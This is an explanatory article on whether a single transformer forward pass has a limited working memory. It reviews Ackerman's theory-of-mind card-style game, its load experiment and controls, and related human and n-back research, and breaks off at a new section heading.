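# Does a single transformer forward pass have a limited working memory? Evidence from cognitive-load experiments

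## Forward passes, working memory and cognitive load

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts one token at a time. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. A forward pass is a single run of this network, from the input text to the prediction of the next token. In psychology, working memory is the limited system that keeps information available to people while they use it, such as the running total in mental arithmetic.

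*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested models in a text game about what other players know. Several models did worse when the players' beliefs changed more often, but not when the story merely contained more events. Ackerman interpreted this as suggestive evidence for "something akin to limited-capacity working memory" inside a single forward pass. Whether this interpretation is right depends on what a forward pass can store, what limits human working memory, and how much we can infer about the cause of a performance drop under load.

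### The false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to represent oneself and others as agents whose knowledge, beliefs and intentions guide their actions. Psychologists usually test it with a short story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child hearing the story then has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "the box" ignores Sally's belief and reports where the marble is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the design in 1983 with a different story, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the Sally-Anne version in 1985. Most children begin to pass at around four.

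A language model can take the same test by continuing a written version of the story. Ackerman cites a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, and adds that recent frontier models reach human level. Correct answers are hard to interpret because the training data probably includes these stories and many others about mistaken beliefs, so a model may recognise the pattern without tracking anyone's belief. Longer stories make it harder to rely on pattern recognition alone. Suppose Anne moves the marble to the box, then puts it back in the basket before Sally returns. Sally's belief has gone from true to false and back to true, although she has learned nothing. She will look in the basket, as in the original story, but this time the marble will be there. A solver who remembers only that Anne moved the marble while Sally was away will wrongly answer yes when asked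 whether Sally is mistaken.

### How a transformer produces a token

An example input is the original story followed by the words "Sally will look for the marble in the". The program splits this text into tokens, gives each one a position, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020).

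*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer reads from the stream, computes a result and adds it back. That result stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. After the top layer, the network converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "basket" should score high if the earlier steps have worked.

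A layer has two parts. One part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each position's vector separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head working at one position gives a score to that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the head adds to position i the vector

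O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V · xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and V and O are matrices that the model learned in training. V picks out what to copy, and O determines the form in which the head writes it down. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of where to look (A) is separate from the choice of what to carry over (O and V). A head can therefore look in the right place and still bring back something unhelpful.

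The sum runs only over position i and the positions before it. Later text therefore cannot change the computation at "Anne moves the marble", so the program can store the results from each layer and reuse them at later positions. This store, called the key-value cache, lets the model write a long answer without reprocessing the whole prompt for every new token.

### What "held in mind" could mean

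Ackerman proposes that models hold representations of other players' beliefs "in mind during a single forward pass". The phrase has a fairly clear meaning for a person, because the words of a story are gone once spoken, but in a transformer, a head at the last position can still attend to "Sally leaves the room" at any layer. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, concludes from this that nothing is forgotten, so any limit must arise when the model retrieves an earlier item and uses it.

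*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on repeating 50 digits in order. Their accuracy was 99% to 100%, whereas people can repeat about seven digits. When the models had to reverse just 15 digits, accuracy ranged from 0% to 83% depending on the model. The models produced each digit in a separate forward pass, so the results are better evidence of how well they can access the text than of what one pass can do.

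However, Gong's argument concerns lists of letters. Sally's belief differs from a letter in a list because no sentence in the story states it. The network has to infer the belief from who was in the room at each point, and it has to represent the result somewhere for a later step to use it.

The limit might lie in the residual stream at the last position, where the model forms its answer. A shortage of room there would be the closest match to a limited working memory. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to "memory" or "bandwidth" and expect them to be in heavy demand, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also saw hints that some attention heads and neurons clear out what earlier layers wrote, as a kind of memory management. But a large model's stream has thousands of dimensions, and a head often works with only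 64 or 128, so the beliefs of three or four characters may not fill it.

The model could also store the belief at an earlier position. By the middle layers, the residual stream at the end of "Anne moves the marble to the box" may already encode that Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket, so the last position only has to fetch it. This kind of storage grows with the text, because each new sentence adds positions with their own vectors. If models work this way, any drop in performance from extra belief changes would have to come from computing or fetching the beliefs rather than from limited storage.

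Depth also limits what a forward pass can do. An attention head in layer 10 can read only what the nine layers below it have produced, at its own position or at earlier ones. A chain of steps that each depend on the previous one therefore cannot pass through more layers than the model has, however long the text is. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, give the example of completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine was". The network must identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. They cite Biran and colleagues (2024), who found that early layers resolve the first step and later layers often fail to complete the second. A story with many belief changes could cause the same problem if the network has to process the changes in order. It would be misleading to call this a memory limit, because the network would run out of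 layers while it could still attend to every word of the story.

Reasoning tokens relax the limit on depth. A "thinking" model writes intermediate text before it answers, and each token of that text takes another forward pass and then becomes part of the input. Once the model has written "Sally still believes it is in the basket", later passes can use all their layers to build on that sentence. Ackerman therefore relies most on "nonthinking" models, which are allowed to output only their chosen action. Writing out an action can still take several passes, but the first token determines the choice, and nearly all the errors occur there.

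### Working memory in people

The modern concept of working memory goes back to Baddeley and Hitch's *Working Memory* (1974). They found remarkably little evidence for the assumption, common among psychologists at the time, that the short-term store people use to repeat back a phone number also serves as a workspace for thinking. Based on their experiments, they proposed a "work space" of limited capacity, which people divide between storing and processing information, and a more passive store that holds a small amount of speech-like material. Working memory therefore includes processing as well as storage, which distinguishes it from short-term memory.

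*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) gave psychology its most famous estimate of how much people can hold in working memory, although Miller suspected that the many sevens he had collected were a coincidence. Items are hard to count because people regroup what they hear. A listener who recognizes the abbreviations in FBICBSIBMIRS can remember four items instead of twelve letters. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) calls such groups chunks and argues that when experimenters prevent regrouping and silent rehearsal, the average limit is about four chunks, with a range of three to five. Cowan leaves out experiments in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can then empty their working memory and fill it again. A transformer with the story in its input is always in that situation, since the story stays available to it.

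Psychologists agree that working memory is limited but disagree about why. One old explanation is that memories decay over time. Decay has no obvious counterpart in a network whose input does not fade, and support for it has weakened in human research too. The University of Zurich's *The Capacity Limit of Working Memory*, a page about its researchers' work on the problem, says decay is "probably not" the cause. The explanations that could apply to a language model are slots, resources and interference.

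According to the slot account, working memory has a fixed number of slots. Each slot holds one item accurately, and any further items are lost. In *Changing concepts of working memory*, Ma, Husain and Bays (2014) describe what this account predicts for a task in which people see several coloured shapes and later pick the colour of one of them from a colour wheel. With four slots, answers should be equally precise for one to four shapes. With more than four shapes, they should be a mix of precise answers and random guesses.

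The resource account sets no maximum number of items. People divide a limited supply of some representational medium among the items, so every memory becomes noisier as the number of items grows. Ma and colleagues favour this view because errors on the colour wheel increase smoothly from the smallest displays upwards, with no step at four. People can also remember one item more precisely when they know it matters, but they then remember the others less precisely. The dispute has continued partly because a very imprecise memory can look just like a guess, as *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* points out. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) call themselves agnostic between slots and resources, and add that usable capacity is a few items either way.

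On the interference account, working memory is limited because memories interfere with one another, not because a resource runs out. Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling working memory*, built a small neural network that stores each item by linking it to a marker for its place in the list. The markers overlap and the links are superimposed, so each item becomes harder to recover cleanly as the network stores more. The account predicts that people will confuse items within a list, and Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found this pattern. Participants made more errors on longer word lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely one that had not been on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged.

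### What a load manipulation can show

In a load manipulation, researchers raise one demand of a task and hold the others fixed to see whether performance falls. Baddeley and Hitch relied on this method, and their first three experiments show how hard it is to identify why performance falls. Volunteers judged whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" correctly described a pair of letters. Holding one or two extra letters in memory did not reliably change their speed. Holding six did slow a group whose answers counted only if they then recalled all six letters: their average time rose from 2.73 to 4.73 seconds. A second group, told that both tasks mattered equally, slowed by only a fifth of a second but recalled far fewer letters.

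Baddeley and Hitch saw two possible explanations for the delay besides a store shared by reasoning and remembering. People seemed to have rehearsed the letters before they began to reason, since the delay was about the same for easy and hard sentences. The tasks might also have competed for the machinery of speech, with no overlap in storage. In the next experiment, people therefore had to keep talking while they reasoned. Reasoning took 2.79 seconds in silence, 3.13 while repeating "the", 3.22 while repeatedly counting from one to six, and 4.27 while repeating six random digits. Holding the digits slowed people much more than speaking alone did, and this time the delay was longer for hard sentences than for easy ones. Baddeley and Hitch argued for a shared work space only after making these comparisons.

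If performance falls when one demand rises but stays level when another does, a load experiment shows that performance depends on the first demand. It doesn't by itself show why, since quite different mechanisms can predict the same drop. The review *Working Memory and Attention* describes two theories in which demanding mental work competes with memory for attention. In one, every stored item needs a constant share of attention. In the other, storage itself needs no attention, but items decay unless attention returns to refresh them. Both theories predict that people will remember less when they are busy.

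The pattern of interference between two tasks can help show whether they draw on the same resource. Doherty and Logie (2016), in *Resource-sharing in multiple-component working memory*, measured each participant's memory span and then set memory loads just below and just above it. Accuracy on a second, spatial task fell only when the load exceeded the participant's span, and making the spatial task harder did not impair memory. If both tasks drew on a single pool, we would expect each to impair the other.

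Even a clear and selective drop in a language model's accuracy has several possible explanations. When beliefs change more often, a limited memory store might overflow, or one character's belief might interfere with the answer about another's. The updates might need more layers than the model has. Or the model might never have tracked beliefs, and instead have used a rule of thumb that fails on the harder stories. Accuracy scores alone will seldom distinguish these explanations, but researchers can also examine a model's internal computations, far more precisely than they can a person's.

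Researchers mainly use two tools, probes and causal interventions. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to read a piece of information, such as where Sally thinks the marble is, from the model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, though the model may not use it. In a causal intervention, researchers change the internal vectors, for instance by copying one attention head's output from a run on a different story or by erasing whatever encodes a particular item, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the part they altered contributes to the answer.

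## The hidden-object game and its two kinds of load

Ackerman published the experiment in March 2026 and later revised it to add control tests. It is a text game that rewards players for acting on what the other players know. In the main test, models score only by choosing the right action, without having to describe anything, because they may recognise familiar stories about mistaken beliefs. The approach comes from experiments on apes and infants, who cannot report what they think others believe. Ackerman had already used it in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) to test what models know about themselves without relying on their self-reports.

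### The rules and a worked turn

The game has four players. A and B form the Blue team, C and D form the Red team, and the model plays A, who is addressed as "you". Each prompt contains the full rules and one scenario, in which players put objects into a bag, a box or a basket, move them around, and enter or leave the room. A container holds at most one object. Nobody can see inside the containers, but players notice everything that happens while they are in the room. While outside, they learn only who enters and leaves. The scenario ends with an announcement that a particular player will have to name the contents of a particular container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point.

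Before the answer, A may take one action. A can Ask another player what is in one container, Tell another player what is in one, or Pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing. Messages are private, and players may lie.

In the sample prompt that Ackerman prints, all the players start in the room with three empty containers. Four events follow:

| Event | Contents of the bag | What B thinks is in the bag | B's epistemic state |
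|---|---|---|---|
| B puts an apple in the bag | apple | apple | knowledge |
| B leaves the room | apple | apple | true belief |
| D moves the apple from the bag to the box | nothing | apple | false belief |
| D puts a ball in the bag | ball | apple | false belief |

B then has to say what is in the bag. If A passes, B will answer "apple" and Blue will get nothing. If A tells B about the ball, Blue loses half a point but gains one, so the correct action is Tell(B, bag, ball). If D had never touched the bag, B would have answered correctly without help, and telling B would have wasted half a point. To choose well, the model has to account for what is in the bag, what B thinks is in it, whether the two differ, and which team B is on.

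The table also shows how the game separates knowledge from belief. While in the room, B knows what is in the bag, but once outside, B can only have beliefs about its contents, because they might change at any moment.

### The four tasks

Ackerman used 26 scenarios, each with its own combination of who must answer and what each player knows. He gave each model every scenario ten times, with different objects and containers. The scenarios make up four tasks. Each task has two plausible actions and is balanced so that always choosing the same one would score 50%.

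In the Self Knowledge task, A has to answer the question and B knows the right answer. If A has been in the room throughout, A should pass. If A has left while other players stayed behind, A should ask B. The task is difficult because the story mentions no change to the container in either case. The rules say that the text will not describe to players what happens in the room while they are outside, so the model has to realise that the contents may have changed while A was away.

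The other three tasks mostly concern what other players know. In Teammate Knowledge, B has to answer. A should pass if B stayed in the room, and tell B about the change if B left and missed it. In True vs False Belief, B also has to answer, but has left the room in every scenario. A should tell B about the change if B's belief is now wrong, and pass if it is still correct, either because nobody touched the container or because somebody put the original object back.

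Both tasks include scenarios in which B has a false belief and A should tell, but they differ in the scenarios where A should pass. A model that told B whenever B had left the room, and otherwise passed, would score 100% on Teammate Knowledge and 50% on True vs False Belief. Only True vs False Belief requires a player to compare what B believes with what is really in the container.

Teammate vs Opponent tests whether the model takes sides into account. A should give B information when B needs it and get information from B when B has it, but should not help or rely on C or D. Passing is the expected answer in the scenarios with an opponent. When an opponent has to answer, Ackerman also counts a lie as correct, since it is unclear whether the opponent would believe it. For those scenarios, a separate measure called strategic deception requires the model to give up half a point to lie when the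 opponent believes the truth, and to pass when the opponent is already mistaken.

### Why one token settles the choice

The prompt ends with the three permitted actions and a colon. "Ask", "Tell" and "Pass" begin with different tokens, so the forward pass that produces the first token of a nonthinking model's reply picks the action. That pass can use the rules and the story, but no reasoning the model has already written out. Ackerman found nearly all the errors in that first token, so models must choose the wrong kind of action far more often than they choose the right kind but name the wrong object.

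The order of the prompt makes the task harder, because the rules come first, then the story, and then who must answer. Later text cannot change the computation at earlier positions, so the network processes D's moves with no information about whether the question will concern B or C, the bag or the box. It can either work out several players' beliefs about several containers in advance or do this only once the question appears, when a few dozen tokens remain before the answer. Accuracy alone cannot show which a model does, though only the first resembles holding several beliefs in mind.

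It is also somewhat uncertain whether commercial models answer in a single pass. Ackerman reached all the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers' models. OpenRouter's *GPT-5.2 Chat* (2025) describes that model as using "adaptive reasoning" to think selectively about harder queries. If it did so during the game, reasoning tokens contributed to its choices even though its visible output was only an action. This would matter a good deal because GPT-5.2 Chat is the only one of the seven models in the control tests that does well on True vs False Belief without help.

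### Accuracy with and without reasoning tokens

Ackerman tested 28 models from seven providers, all released since May 2024, and ran reasoning models both with and without reasoning. Each scenario was sent in a separate request, so nothing carried over from one turn to the next. Ten people also played the game. They saw each scenario once, could reopen the rules at any time, and did well on all four tasks. Ackerman recruited them through Slack channels about AI alignment and suspects that they are more intelligent and attentive than most people, so their scores show only that the scenarios are unambiguous and that people can do the tasks.

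Older nonthinking models generally did badly. On the three tasks about other players, newer nonthinking models scored higher, and the most recent ones matched or exceeded the human scores. On Self Knowledge, no nonthinking model scored notably above chance, and a model's score was unrelated to its release date, its general ability or its results on the other tasks. Scores on the other tasks tended to correlate with each other.

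Models did much better when they could write reasoning tokens before acting. Even older models then did well on the tasks about other players, and several recent ones reached the human level on Self Knowledge. Scores improved most in scenarios where the right move was to hold back. Without reasoning tokens, models tended to tell the answering player the contents whether or not it helped, which could by itself keep True vs False Belief scores near 50%.

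Reasoning did not always prevent Self Knowledge errors. Ackerman prints three attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at nearly identical scenarios. In the first, C puts a stapler in the box and A leaves. The model wrote that C might have moved the stapler since and that B would have seen this, so it correctly asked B. In the second, C puts a brick in the basket and A leaves. The model quoted the rule about events that absent players do not see, but then inferred that nothing had changed because the story described no change, and passed.

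In the third attempt, the model considered asking B but also did some arithmetic. Asking B guarantees a correct answer for a net gain of half a point. Passing earns a whole point if the object is still there and nothing if it is not. If the object is still there with probability p, passing earns p points on average, so it beats asking when p is above 0.5. The rules don't specify p, so a player who thinks objects usually stay put has a reason to pass. The action that Ackerman scores as correct in these scenarios is therefore debatable, even though the human players mostly chose it. This problem doesn't arise when B has a false belief, because A knows what is in the container and knows that B will get it wrong.

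### What the controls rule out

A low score on the game might mean that a model cannot work out what the players know. It might also mean that the model misunderstood the rules or the scoring. Ackerman's revised version includes two control tests to separate these possibilities, run on nonthinking models that had shown at least partial success and were still available. Seven models took the first control. When they chose actions in the ordinary scenarios, their scores in per cent were:

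| Model | Self Knowledge | Teammate Knowledge | True vs False Belief | Teammate vs Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 50 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 98.3 | 60 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 86.7 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 91.7 | 56.7 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 90 | 63.3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 54 |

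These figures do not fit one of the paper's headline claims, that nonthinking models older than GPT-5 fail at all the tasks and do no better than chance. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, before GPT-5 (August 2025), yet it scored 90% on Teammate Knowledge, where each model had 60 trials. It also scored 77% on Teammate vs Opponent, almost the same as GPT-5.2 Chat. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, scored 76.7% on Teammate Knowledge. The claim is more accurate for True vs False Belief, where Claude Sonnet 4 is close to chance and GPT-4o is only a little above it. But newer models have trouble with that task too. The average without GPT-5.2 Chat is 58.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% despite a nearly perfect result on Teammate Knowledge.

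For the first control, Ackerman replaced the story with a list that stated each player's epistemic state outright. The rules, actions and points stayed the same. Average accuracy rose from 64.3% to 97.4% on True vs False Belief, from 53.2% to 91.9% (with a wide 95% confidence interval of 72.1% to 100%) on Self Knowledge, and from 89.3% to 98.1% on Teammate Knowledge. Most of these models could evidently apply the rules correctly once they had the relevant facts. They also asked B in the Self Knowledge scenarios, which suggests that the penalty for asking was not what had stopped them in the story version.

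The gains were smaller on tasks involving opponents. Scores rose from 60.9% to 76.6% on Teammate vs Opponent, and from 14.8% to 28.6% on strategic deception. The models still made many mistakes when given every player's state, so at least some of their trouble with opponents doesn't come from tracking beliefs. They may have failed to infer that withholding information, or paying to spread a lie, would help their own team. The tasks concerning only B are therefore much cleaner evidence about memory.

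The list is a strong test of whether models understand the game, but it gives only weak evidence about why they fail on the stories. With the list, the network doesn't have to follow events in order, infer what each player believes, store the results or retrieve the right one at the end. A model that was bad at any one of these steps would improve. So would a model that had never tracked beliefs and had relied on a rule of thumb, because the list states the beliefs for it.

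The second control tells us more about where the difficulty lies. Ackerman kept the ordinary scenarios but, instead of asking for an action, asked questions that the models answered in one word. All seven models except Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part. They were right 95.0% of the time about whether the teammate knew the contents. When the teammate had a false belief, they correctly named the object the teammate had in mind 99.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on that question, although it scored only 60% on True vs False Belief when it had to act.

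So these models can work out the content of B's mistaken belief from the story with no reasoning tokens, but True vs False Belief requires more than that. To answer the question, a model only has to name the object B has in mind, which it could find by looking for the last object that went into the container while B was present. To determine whether B is right, the network also has to find the present contents and compare them with B's belief, and then use the result to choose between Tell and Pass. Ackerman concludes that the models are weak at tracking epistemic states "in a format necessary to support reasoning". The results fit this description, but they fit equally well with models that represent B's belief perfectly and fail at the comparison.

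*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between prediction and action. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond sensibly to their behaviour. Many open models predicted their partners well but struggled to adapt to them, even when the partners followed extremely simple strategies. Claude Opus 4.6's two scores look like another case of this gap, within a single story and a single turn.

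Self Knowledge is different because the models also did badly on the verbal questions. They averaged 61.5%, with GPT-5.2 Chat and Claude Opus 4.6 both at 52.5%. No points depended on these answers, so the gamble on passing cannot fully explain the low scores in the game. Gemini 3 Flash is a partial exception, scoring 77.5% on the questions and 50% on the actions. Ackerman suggests that models fail to treat themselves as players subject to the same rules as the others, and notes that children develop a comparable understanding of their own ignorance only after age five.

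### More events or more changes of belief

The load experiment tests whether the game is harder for models when stories are longer or beliefs change more often. Ackerman wrote three more sets of scenarios for it. One has more events than the original scenarios but no more epistemic state transitions, so comparing it with the originals measures the effect of event load. The other two have the same number of events as each other, but one has more transitions, so comparing them measures the effect of transition load. In both comparisons, the load effect is the percentage by which performance falls.

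Two made-up stories show how the second comparison works. In both, B sees an apple go into the bag, leaves the room, and will have to say what is in the bag. In the first story, D then moves the apple to the box and back, so B's belief goes from true to false and back to true. In the second, D puts a brick in the box and then moves it to the basket, so B's belief about the bag stays true throughout. The stories have the same number of events, and A should pass in both. If models do worse on the first, the number of events cannot be the reason.

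This is better than simply making stories longer, which would increase the amount of text, the number of distractions and the number of belief changes all at once. However, it is hard to hold constant how much a story says about the container in the question. Both of D's moves in the first story involve the apple and the bag, while neither does in the second. A story with more belief changes will tend to have more sentences about the target container, and those sentences will contradict one another about what is in it. A drop in performance under higher transition load could therefore come from the transitions themselves or from the amount of conflicting information about the answer. Separating the two would take filler events that mention the target container equally often without changing whether B knows what is in it. Moves that B watches from inside the room would work, since they change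 what B thinks is in the container but B still knows the contents.

The made-up pair raises a second difficulty for the idea of limited capacity. At the end of either story, the network needs the same information, namely that there is an apple in the bag and that B thinks so. The extra transitions add steps but nothing more to store, unless the network also keeps B's earlier beliefs. A classic test of capacity would instead increase the number of beliefs that matter at the same moment, by adding more absent players or more containers that the question might be about.

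### Which models showed a cost

For nonthinking models, Ackerman found that extra events had small, inconsistent effects. "Certain kinds" of extra transitions did lower performance, and the drop appeared among the models that could do Teammate Knowledge and True vs False Belief in the first place. Results on the new scenarios otherwise matched the pattern of the main experiment, so the load sets do not seem to have been unusual in some unrelated way.

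Event load had no consistent effect on the models' performance. If they struggled with the game because the prompts were long or the stories crowded, more events should have hurt them. Ackerman cites this, along with the good results of human players and of models given the list of epistemic states, as evidence that the game is not simply too complicated.

Thinking models also did worse with more transitions. This fits poorly with a limit that is supposed to lie within one forward pass, since a thinking model can write each belief down as it changes, though Ackerman does not treat it as a puzzle. Extra events hurt the thinking models too, which Ackerman attributes to more description giving them more opportunities "to talk themselves into confusion". On Self Knowledge they showed no load effects, and Ackerman takes this as suggestive but inconclusive evidence that they solve that task without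 tracking mental states as the story unfolds.

Nonthinking models were already at chance on Self Knowledge, so extra load could hardly have lowered their scores. The same problem affects much of the evidence from True vs False Belief. A model that scores 98.3% with few transitions can drop 48 points before it reaches chance, but one that scores 56.7% can drop fewer than seven, and with 60 trials a difference of that size is well within the noise. Ackerman's averages for the load sets cover 22 nonthinking models, many of which probably started near chance. A small average effect on this task would therefore be weak evidence about how extra transitions affect a capable model. The result for capable models depends on very few cases, including GPT-5.2 Chat, which may have used hidden reasoning.

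More models score high enough on Teammate Knowledge for a drop to show, but a drop there is harder to interpret because a model can do well by tracking whether B is in the room. B's knowledge becomes mere belief when B leaves, and a belief can become knowledge again when B returns and sees the container change. If the extra transitions come from such movements, a model might do worse because it loses track of where B is, even if it never represented what B believes.

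The design also has only two levels of transition load, fewer and more, which is enough to test whether accuracy drops as load increases but not to show the shape of the decline. A store with room for a fixed number of items should work well up to that number and then begin to fail. If each transition instead carried a small risk of error, accuracy would decline from the start. For example, a model that handles each transition correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get through three without a mistake about 86% of the time and through five about 77% of the time, even with no capacity limit. Comparing two levels would show a drop in either case. With five or six levels, researchers could look for the point at which accuracy starts to fall, as psychologists do when they measure how many items people can remember.

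The effects of load on the models also can't be compared with human results from the same game, because the ten human players saw only the original scenarios. People might slow down or make more mistakes when beliefs change repeatedly, or they might reread the story and do as well as before. The effects on the models are similar to those of working memory load in other human experiments, but nobody has shown that this game places a load on human working memory.

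### What Ackerman claims

Ackerman makes the working-memory claim in the abstract, and only as a suggestion. In the discussion, Ackerman draws a more modest conclusion from the same results, which is that the game requires players to track epistemic states and that successful models do track them. Ackerman's evidence is that these models' performance depends on how many times those states change, not on how much happens.

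The experiment supports the second claim much better than the first. A model that ignored beliefs and responded only to the length of the story should not do worse when the number of transitions rises but the number of events stays the same. The models' processing must therefore be sensitive to the transitions, or to features of the text that accompany them. Showing that the models have a store with limited capacity would require evidence about what the network keeps and how much it can hold, and Ackerman did not examine the models' internal activations. The paper lists the mechanisms behind the models' performance as a question for future research.

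How widely the results apply is also uncertain, because they come from one game with one set of rules, and from models up to Anthropic's Claude 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 series. Ackerman calls the work preliminary and recommends trying other game setups and newer models. He does not claim that models are inherently unable to represent their own ignorance without reasoning tokens.

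Ackerman asked models the verbal questions only about the standard scenarios, where they named the content of B's false belief almost perfectly. Asking the same questions about the high-transition stories would show whether that ability breaks down as beliefs change more often, and would not require access to a model's internals. If models could no longer say what B believed, the extra transitions would have damaged the belief representation or the network's access to it. If they still answered correctly but chose the wrong action, the problem would be in comparing B's belief with the facts or in acting on the comparison.

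## The case for a limited-capacity store

The most literal reading of Ackerman's load result is that a model has a finite capacity for keeping information available, and that frequent belief changes use it up. The capacity could be room in the residual stream or a limit on how many facts the layers can keep apart, and it need not be a separate part of the network. The essential claim is that different demands share this capacity, so each one leaves less for the others.

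If that is right, accuracy should fall as the number of items rises, either gradually or, if the store has a fixed number of slots, once they are full. Unrelated information should also compete for space. If a list of digits and B's beliefs occupy the same store, a longer list should make a model worse at predicting B. Because the capacity belongs to the model, a model that holds more than another in one task should usually hold more in other tasks.

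The trade-off is the most informative of these predictions. Under almost any theory, accuracy falls as the number of items grows, and a model that is better overall will do better on most tasks whether or not it has a larger store. But without a shared capacity, it is much harder to explain why remembering digits should make it harder to track beliefs.

The length of the model's answer also matters. In an answer of several hundred tokens, a model can lose its place or make early mistakes that lead to later ones, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence about how much a single forward pass can hold.

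### The n-back task

The idea of measuring a language model's working memory capacity goes back to *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024), which reports experiments from 2023. The experiments used the n-back task, a standard test of human working memory. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier.

The researchers tested ChatGPT on 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of three levels, n = 1, 2 and 3. They used d' (sensitivity), which is 0 at chance, to measure how well its responses separated matches from non-matches. They defined capacity as the n at which d' falls to about 1. For ChatGPT this was n = 3, where people's performance also typically drops. GPT-4 did far better, and six smaller open models did much worse.

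This is good evidence in one respect, because ChatGPT replied to each letter with a single character, so each decision came from one forward pass. Even in a version that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it had to answer before explaining, although its earlier explanations stayed in the conversation and were available to later passes.

It is less clear that the task measures storage. A person doing the 3-back version must remember the last three letters in order. *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) objects that the earlier letters are still in a model's input. The model needs only one of them, so raising n changes which letter it has to find without increasing the number it has to hold.

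Another result fits poorly with a limited-capacity store. In a spatial version of the task, an X appeared in one cell of a grid drawn with text characters. ChatGPT did better with larger grids, even though they take up more text. Gong and colleagues suggest that the positions may interfere less with one another in a larger grid. Gong's later work on the letter task also attributes the limit to interference.

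### Values that keep changing

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) used a task closer to Ackerman's game. The model reads a stream of updates to several keys, which are categories such as "tools" or "landform". The value for tools might be "plunger", then "ruler", then "hammer", with updates to other keys in between. At the end, the model must give each key's latest value. As with B's changing beliefs, every update makes an earlier fact obsolete.

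With 46 keys, Wang and Sun raised the number of updates per key from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same key. As the number of updates grew, these errors shifted from values just before the final update to values further back, and under the heaviest loads models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

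Among 30 open models, those in larger size classes were more resistant to the extra updates (p = 0.005), while context length, the amount of text a model can accept, did not predict resistance (p = 0.886). This fits the capacity view, which distinguishes how much a model can read from how much it can keep track of at once. However, size and context length together explained only 26% of the differences between models, and larger models are better at most tasks.

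Wang and Sun's main argument for a single capacity is that different loads have similar effects. Accuracy also fell log-linearly when they added keys or made each value longer by joining several words. In another test, they kept the stream the same length, with all 46 keys updated equally often, and changed only how many keys the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two keys and below 5% with 46. They conclude that these loads are interchangeable and all consume one limited resource.

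The fixed-length test is the strongest part of this argument, because it rules out input length as the cause. But reporting 46 keys takes 46 sentences, so the output still grew with the load. By the time the model reaches the thirtieth key, it has written 29 sentences, and some may be wrong. Accuracy on the first key alone would be much closer to a test of one forward pass.

Similar curves also don't show that the loads share a resource. Longer values could lower accuracy simply because they contain more words that could be wrong. If each word had an independent 9% chance of error, a model would get 39% of ten-word values right and 2% of forty-word values, close to what Wang and Sun found (below 40%, and near zero for most models). To show that loads are interchangeable, one would have to trade one for another, for example by measuring how many more updates a model can handle when it has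 ten fewer keys to track, and then check that the same rate holds elsewhere.

The order of the updates also affects accuracy. When Wang and Sun presented them in sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. A simple store should fill up at the same rate in both cases, because the number of updates is the same. A limited store could still explain the difference if an orderly stream makes old values easier to discard, but then the limit depends on how well the model discards information as well as on how much it can hold.

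Models seemed able to discard information when given the right cue. Telling them to forget earlier values hardly helped, but inserting a fake exchange worked much better. In it, a user asks for the current values and an assistant gives made-up ones, as if that task were finished. With this cue, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it otherwise did on 30 to 45. The old values may have stopped taking up space, or they may have stopped competing with the new ones when the model retrieved an answer.

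### Capacity measured in rules

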